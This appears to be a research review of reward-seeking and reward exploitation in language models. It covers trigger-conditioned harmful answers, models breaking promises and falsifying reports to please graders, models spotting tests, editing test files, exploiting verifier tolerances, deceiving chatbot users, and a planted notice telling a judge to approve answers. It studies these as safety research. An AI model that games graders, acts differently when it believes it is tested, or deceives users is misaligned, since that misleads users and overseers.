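In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (November 2026), Khursheed, Morris and Roger trained the open model gpt-oss-20b to answer harmful requests only if the user claimed to be one of its graders. In an opening paragraph, the user made this claim, threatened low scores for cautious answers, and asked the model to keep the conversation secret. Before training, the model gave no harmful answers with or without this paragraph. After 150 training steps, it gave harmful answers to 96% of new requests that included the paragraph and under 1% of those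 without it.

In its reasoning before 94% of the harmful answers, the model cited the grader's wish for full answers as a reason to comply. In 22% of cases, it also noted that the conversation might be a test. Training had not directly rewarded such reasoning, because the judge that supplied the reward was given only the final answers.

However, Khursheed and colleagues deliberately rewarded the difference in behaviour, and they trained only one model this way. In their main experiment, the trigger was a harmful request rewritten as a mathematics problem. Harmful answers to rewritten requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps but stayed rare for the plain versions. A model can therefore learn to behave selectively from a cue unrelated to graders, and the claim to be a grader may have worked mainly as a trigger.

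The model also responded to a paraphrase that avoided the original wording, so it had learned more than the exact words. It responded less when the user denied being a grader. But the experiment shows only how easily a model can learn to act on a user's claim to be a grader, not whether ordinary training would teach it to.

### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader instead of relying on written reasoning. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and training manuals. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards a certain behaviour, and the other's described a grader that rewards the opposite. If the copies then behave differently on the same task, the cause is probably their different beliefs about the grader.

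Each set of documents described the grader and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, as having opposite preferences. Otherwise, a model that learned the grader liked a certain style of code might infer that users liked it too, and adopt the style to please them. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how any model behaved, so that the model had no behaviour to imitate.

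In the most striking test, the model could finish a programming task only with a restricted editing tool. To obtain access, it had to promise a supervisor never to use the tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, in about 300 attempts:

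| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points at the early checkpoint to 78 at the late one. The belief that the grader rewards finishing the task roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by 68 at the late one. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report, also showed a much larger gap at the late checkpoint.

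The late checkpoint's rate was already close to 87% before it had read any of the documents, so the documents did not make it much more dishonest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty had a larger effect. The model then usually kept its promise, even though its documents described a leadership that preferred a finished task.

Højmark and colleagues also tested whether later checkpoints simply absorb documents better, using harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tasks, the average effect of the documents grew during training whenever the documents set the grader against another party. It changed much less when they set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. This suggests that the model had become more sensitive to the grader in particular. However, the growth was uneven, and the evidence for it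 was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks.

### A stronger claim than exploitation

Højmark and colleagues measure what they call reward-seeking, the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A model can come to exploit raters' limits without doing this, because training reinforces whatever behavior the raters reward. For example, a model's wrong answers might become more confident during training because raters approved the confident ones. If the model later learned from documents that raters had begun to penalize confidence, it might keep writing the same way. It would then show no reward-seeking on this test, even though training had exploited the raters' weakness.

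A model can seek reward without exploiting its grader. If the grader never makes a mistake, the model can satisfy it only by giving good answers. Its behavior would match that of a model that aims to give good answers, until the grader's preferences differed from what the developers wanted.

Exploitation and reward-seeking may often develop together. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks with flawed checks. Both had learned to pass by editing the test files. For gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2. By this measure, only gpt-oss-120b became strongly reward-seeking. The comparison may understate reward-seeking in Kimi K2.5, because the documents described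 OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may have little relevance to a model from another company.

The o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The grader in the documents was also automatic, so the results don't show how the model would respond to beliefs about human raters.

### When a model recognizes the test

Højmark and colleagues also tried stating the grader's preference in the prompt, which takes much less compute than training two copies of a model on thousands of documents. The method worked on models that they had instructed to please a particular party, and it showed that both the early and late o3 checkpoints tended to follow the grader. But it did not show the increase in reward-seeking that training on the documents had revealed, and in many comparisons the early checkpoint had the larger gap. Five other tests that put information in the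 prompt gave conflicting results about which checkpoint sought reward more.

The most likely explanation is that the models recognized the stated conflict as a test. Some wrote that the grader's preference might be a trap and chose the other party's style. A model that does this may appear loyal to users or developers because it thinks the real evaluator is looking for loyalty. Reasoning about the test was more common in the late checkpoint than in the early one, so it probably distorted the results most for the late checkpoint, which the researchers most wanted to measure. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would separately reduce its gap.

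A small change to the prompt could reverse the result. When the conflict appeared in the user's message, GPT-5.5 favoured the grader by 19 and 40 percentage points in two comparisons. With a one-line label that encouraged it to think about hidden tests, it leaned against the grader by 9 and 5 points.

Beliefs learned from documents leave no such clue in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues used language models to search about 80,000 responses for signs that a model suspected its new beliefs were part of a test, and confirmed only one case. The search could find only doubts that models wrote down, and more capable models may be better at noticing that someone has altered their beliefs. A small gap is also hard to interpret, because the model may disregard the grader or may have failed to recall the documents during the task.

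## Do outputs gather just inside the limit, and move when it moves?

Evaluators often have a tolerance limit, such as the number of unsupported claims that reviewers will accept in a report. If a policy has learned to exploit such a limit during training, its outputs should bunch just inside the limit and move when the developer moves it. Researchers have hardly studied this bunching in language models, but economists have a standard test for it.

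### Testing for a jump

McCrary (2008), in *Manipulation of the running variable in the regression discontinuity design*, asked how to tell whether people have adjusted a score to fall on the favourable side of a cutoff. If nobody can control the score exactly, about as many people should score just above the cutoff as just below it. A surplus on the favourable side suggests that somebody has adjusted scores to cross the cutoff.

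The test sorts the scores into narrow bins, none of which straddles the cutoff. It then fits a smooth curve to the bins on each side separately and compares the heights of the two curves where they meet the cutoff. For an evaluator's limit, the result would be

jump = ln(density just inside the limit) − ln(density just outside it)

Density is how common outputs are at a given level. A jump of zero means outputs are equally common just inside and just outside the limit, and a jump of 0.69 means they are twice as common just inside it.

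McCrary tried the test on two kinds of vote. In elections to the US House of Representatives, where no party can control the exact count, the Democratic vote share showed no significant jump at 50%. In House votes on bills, where members can make deals beforehand, the test gave strong evidence of manipulation.

The idealized formula for RLHF gives the size of jump to expect. Suppose the starting model's outputs have no jump, and the average reward drops suddenly at the limit. Training multiplies the density on each side by e^(β × reward), so

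jump = β × (reward just inside − reward just outside)

If raters approve 70% of reports just inside the limit and 20% of those just outside, and β is 4, the jump is 2, which makes reports about seven times as common just inside the limit as just outside it. If the reports on both sides are bad and the raters err at random, the raters approve both groups at the same rate and there is no jump.

Counts of unsupported claims are whole numbers, as most ratings are. *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (2026) describes a version of the test for such data, which counts the cases on each side of the limit. This version needs many cases, because even if 60 of 100 reports next to the limit are inside it, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 6% of the time.

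Finding no significant jump in density at a cutoff is weak evidence that there is none. Fitzgerald (2024) ran 45 tests for such a jump on data from 36 publications that compared cases on either side of a cutoff. In over 44% of the tests, the data could not rule out a 50% jump.

No published study appears to have used the test to check whether a language model's outputs gather at an evaluator's limit. The closest is *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024), which concerns classifiers that hand some cases over to a person. It applies the test to the scores that determine which cases are handed over, but only to check that cases on either side of the cutoff can be compared fairly. On some data sets the scores bunched around one or two values, which made the results less reliable. A heavily trained policy could cause the same problem if its outputs are nearly identical.

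### Who moved the scores?

School exams show that evaluators themselves can cause scores to cluster at a limit. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) studied New York's Regents exams, which students must pass to graduate from high school. Teachers graded the exams at their own schools, and scores clustered at the pass marks of 55 and 65. Dee and colleagues estimate that between 2004 and 2010, teachers raised more than 40% of the scores that would have fallen just below a pass mark, or about 6% of all tests.

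The students could hardly have aimed for those scores, because only the graders had the charts for converting points into a final score. Mathematics and science exams with scores from 60 to 64 also had to be graded twice, which gave teachers another look at the students who had narrowly failed. When the state ended this re-scoring in 2011, manipulation fell by about 80%. In 2012, teachers from other schools took over the grading, and the manipulation disappeared.

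England's phonics check, in which pupils read 40 words aloud to a teacher, had a similar pattern. Tes reported a huge spike in scores at the pass mark of 32 in both 2012 and 2013. Schools Week reported a smaller spike in a later year than in those first two, when teachers knew the pass mark in advance.

Language-model judges can cluster their scores at certain values even with no incentive to do so. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026), a model graded 12,100 English essays on a scale from 0 to 5. It gave 22.6% of them exactly 3.0 and placed 60.1% in the middle of three bands, compared with 54.3% under the official grades. If a developer set the pass mark at 3.0, this judge's scores would cluster there even for essays that no trained model had written.

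Researchers should therefore measure the flaw itself, not the evaluator's score. In the reports example, a separate checker would count the unsupported claims, and the researcher would test whether those counts jump at the limit.

### A verifier that accepts near misses

Egashira and colleagues gave one of their arithmetic verifiers a tolerance limit, so that it accepted wrong answers within 10% of the right one, or within 100% in a second version. If the right answer was 500, the first version accepted anything between 450 and 550, and the second anything between 0 and 1,000.

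The false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50, and accuracy then stalled, as it had with the keyword "Certainly". Qwen finished at 69.2% with the narrower band and 66.9% with the wider one, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. OLMo finished at 54.3% and 50.8%, compared with 93.5%.

The rise in the false positive rate alone does not show exploitation. A model that gets better at arithmetic will make smaller mistakes, which fall inside the band even if nobody rewards them.

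In a more informative experiment, Egashira and colleagues cut the band in half, so that the verifier accepted near misses only above the right answer or only below it. If the models' mistakes had merely become smaller, they should have fallen on both sides, and a one-sided band would have accepted about half of them. But the false positive rate again came close to 1. A natural tendency to overestimate could explain this only for the band above the right answer. The models had probably learned to err in whichever direction the verifier accepted.

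The one-sided bands also left the models, especially OLMo, less accurate than the full band did, even though the one-sided bands accepted fewer wrong answers at the start.

Egashira and colleagues do not report where in the band the wrong answers fell, so nobody knows whether they gathered near its edge. There is little reason to expect that they did, because a sum that was 9% off earned the same reward as one that was 2% off, and the models gained nothing by moving outwards. Since answers outside such a band earn nothing, the idealized formula predicts a jump at its edge. It does not predict a cluster just inside the edge, which would require the reward to keep growing up to the limit.

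With a different training algorithm, accuracy stayed level until about step 200 and then declined slightly. As the decline began, the model wrote more answers that were nearly correct but still wrong, which hints at how its answers moved.

Even a very narrow band can keep a model from improving. Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions. Its accuracy fell during training at every band width they tried except the smallest, 0.01% of the right answer, where it stalled. They suggest that this model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding near misses did little to improve it.

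One of the mathematics verifiers examined in *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) has a tolerance of that size. When the right answer was below 10,000, it rejected every answer that was off by one. From 10,000 upwards, it accepted them all, because an error of one was then at most 0.01%. Its false positive rate for these answers averaged 16%, which obscures the jump from 0% to 100% at the threshold.

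### When raters have different limits

Raters differ in what they tolerate, so a group of them has no single limit. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026) states that when the limit of a pass-or-fail check varies at random, the expected reward at any level of error is the probability that the limit is higher than that error.

In an invented example, a model can push some behaviour, such as sounding certain, to any level x. Each rater's approval grows in proportion to x until x passes that rater's own limit, and then falls to zero. The limits follow a normal distribution with an average of 10. Average approval is then proportional to

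x × share of raters whose limit is above x

The table shows the level that earns the most approval for different amounts of spread (standard deviation) in the raters' limits.

| Spread of limits | Best level for the model | Raters who object at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.0 | 2% |
| 1 | 8.4 | 6% |
| 2 | 7.8 | 14% |
| 3 | 7.7 | 23% |
| 4 | 8.0 | 30% |

When the spread is 1, going from 8.4 to 9 would win a little more approval from most raters, but it would raise the share who object from 6% to 16%. The model does best by staying some distance from the average limit, and farther from it if the raters vary more.

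If a model is exploiting raters' limits, its outputs should therefore move closer to the average limit as raters become more consistent. A developer could test this by training one copy of a model with raters who share detailed guidelines and another with raters who don't, provided the guidelines change only the spread of the limits and not their average. The prediction fails when raters disagree widely. Beyond a spread of about 3, the best level rises again because enough raters tolerate extreme behaviour to outweigh the loss of the others' approval.

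McCrary's test would miss exploitation of this kind. With a spread of 1, approval falls gradually between about 8 and 12 instead of dropping sharply at 10, so the formula for RLHF predicts a smooth hump of outputs around 8.4 with no jump. The test suits a fixed rule, such as a verifier's tolerance or a cutoff in a filter. For human raters, a researcher could instead present the same answer at several levels of the behaviour, find where each rater begins to object, and check whether the trained model's outputs lie near the level that is most advantageous given those limits.

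The researcher can then move the limits. If new instructions lowered the raters' average limit from 10 to 6 and left the spread at 1, the best level would drop from 8.4 to about 4.8. Raising the limit on a separate copy of the model would be a stronger test, because a model that had learned to keep the behaviour low regardless of the raters' limit would not be expected to increase it when raters became more lenient.

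### Innocent reasons for a pile-up

Outputs can gather at a limit for reasons unrelated to an evaluator's mistakes. The simplest is that going further earns no extra reward. If a program only has to finish within two seconds, a model that gets it down to 1.9 earns no more reward for making it faster. The programs will bunch just inside the limit, and all of them will be good. Bunching is a sign of exploitation only if reference labels show that the outputs just inside the limit are bad.

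Outputs may also gather just inside a limit because training would have moved them there anyway. Egashira and colleagues used verifiers that accepted any answer in a certain length interval, and found the highest false positive rates when the interval was around 300, close to the average length that answers reached under a correct verifier. Some of those answers would have landed in the interval without any reward for doing so.

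A third cause is repetition. Students who fail an exam retake it until they pass, which thins out the scores just below the pass mark. Dee and colleagues avoided this by using only each student's first attempt. A chatbot that discards rejected drafts and tries again will produce the same gap, even if its training had no effect. A researcher should therefore analyse every draft, including rejected ones.

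Finally, some values are common whatever the limit. The charts that convert Regents points into scores sometimes give two totals the same final score, which creates predictable spikes that Dee and colleagues had to allow for. A language model might similarly tend to give three examples rather than four. Running the test on the starting model as well would show this tendency, because the spike would be there before training.

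### Blocking one kind of mistake

Instead of lowering a limit, a developer can block one kind of mistake completely. If an evaluator that makes random errors becomes more careful in general, it should accept fewer mistakes of every kind, in equal proportion. But blocking a single kind makes the other kinds more common whether the model is exploiting the evaluator's limits or the evaluator is making random errors, so the increase is easy to misread.

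Suppose a model can make three kinds of mistake on a question it cannot answer, each equally common before training. With random error, raters accept 30% of each. With uneven raters, they accept 90% of kind A, 50% of kind B and 20% of kind C. When β is 4, training produces this mix:

| Raters | Kind A | Kind B | Kind C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error, nothing blocked | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Random error, A blocked | 13% | 43% | 43% |
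| Uneven, nothing blocked | 79% | 16% | 5% |
| Uneven, A blocked | 9% | 70% | 21% |

If the raters err at random, B and C gain equally when the developer blocks A. If the raters accept some kinds of mistake more often than others, B replaces A, because they accept it most often after A. So if the model is exploiting the raters' limits, a researcher who has measured their acceptance rates can predict which kind of mistake will replace the blocked one.

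To make their chatbot safer, Williams and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to screen the conversations, and removed the ones it flagged as harmful from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from learning to claim that a failed booking had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter caught less often.

The filter was well placed to catch deception in this setting, since its input included the failed booking and its instructions gave hiding an error from the user as an example of deception. Filtering removed the main alternative to the new tactic but did not create the tactic, since the chatbot trained without a filter also discouraged some users from booking.

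Williams and colleagues tried four versions of the filter. One used a generic question about harm, one a written set of principles, and one a harm score from 1 to 5 with a cutoff at 2. The fourth used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best.

The results in the therapy and politics settings do not fit the idea that outputs stop just inside a limit. The filter removed most of the harmful conversations, and those that remained were borderline at worst. The chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from these, and in most settings the filter kept rejecting a large share of its conversations, which shows that its behaviour had gone past the filter's limit.

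A likely reason is that, in most versions, the researchers dropped rejected conversations, so the chatbot was neither rewarded nor penalized for crossing the limit. It learned from the borderline conversations that users liked encouragement, but not where to stop. The version that used rejected conversations as bad examples should have taught it this, but did not do clearly better, so this explanation may be incomplete.

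### Predicting the successor

Lyu and colleagues tested whether they could predict which flawed pattern would replace a blocked one. They repeated four of their training runs, using a rule to block one flawed pattern in each from the first step. Before training began, they recorded predictions based on exposure. These correctly identified the first pattern the model exploited in three of the four runs, whereas the judge's false positive rate alone did not predict it in any of them.

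Only two of these runs had a successor pattern to predict. In the other two, Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most readily, but the model had first exploited a different one, and it exploited that one again. Fixing an evaluator's most obvious flaw may therefore achieve nothing if the model is exploiting another.

In the two runs where the original winner was blocked, exposure correctly predicted the new winner once. In the other run, it predicted a fake system notice telling the judge to approve the answer. The judge accepted answers with this notice 30% of the time, but it accepted 26% of all the model's answers, so the notice had almost no advantage over an ordinary attempt. The actual winner was a claim that "advanced algorithms" had confirmed the answer. A score that subtracts the average acceptance rate ranked this claim second, and exposure ranked it third.

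All four runs ended in exploitation, which random error by the judge would not explain. Each run reused the starting model, judge and random seed of an earlier one, so luck is also unlikely to explain the change in pattern.

Luck matters more when a developer retrains from scratch. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026) trained agents to score goals in the ice hockey video game NHL26. In 20 runs with nothing blocked, 9 agents settled on one shot and 11 on another, so any two runs had about an even chance of ending with different shots. A developer who blocks a trick, retrains once and sees a different trick should check how often the second trick appears without the block.

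A model can also keep using a blocked trick in a different form. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), models searched for loopholes in simulated systems of rules while the researchers kept adding patches. The models continued to find new loopholes over 100 rounds. In the drug patent and credit card settings, later outputs kept the same underlying exploit but adapted to the wording of the patches. A detector that looks for the original wording would count the patch as a success, so researchers should classify mistakes by how they work rather than by their wording.

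### When tightening simply works

Some fixes are not followed by an obvious new exploit. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes training agents on a mixture of tasks, some of them graded by a lenient language model. The grader penalized invalid tool use too little, which contributed to repeated collapses in reward. The developers strengthened the checks, shortened the attempts, and ended any attempt with zero reward at the first malformed tool call. Training then remained stable from step 170 to step 270.

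Because the developers made these changes together, the result does not show which one mattered. A hundred stable steps is also a short time, since self-praise took about 460 steps to spread in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. But a program can recognize a malformed tool call exactly, so the agents could not get by with a slightly less malformed one. Williams and colleagues had no exact rule for deciding when a chatbot was discouraging a user too much.

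Another way to keep a new exploit from replacing the old one is to use an evaluator with no other easy exploits. xVerify, one of the judges that Lyu and colleagues tested, accepted each of the 14 flawed patterns on at most 0.4% of problems. In the six training runs that used xVerify, the model never learned to exploit any of these patterns, although the same starting models exploited other judges.

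A fix may work cleanly because the evaluator was making random mistakes that a stricter check removed, or because the model was exploiting a flaw that had no close substitute. *Maco-RL* shows why outputs from before the fix matter. In one early run, agents copied exposed reference solutions in 12% of all attempts at a set of programming tasks, but in 43% of the attempts that earned a reward. The developers then removed the exposed solutions. Even if no other trick had replaced the copying, those figures would still show that the evaluator had been rewarding it.
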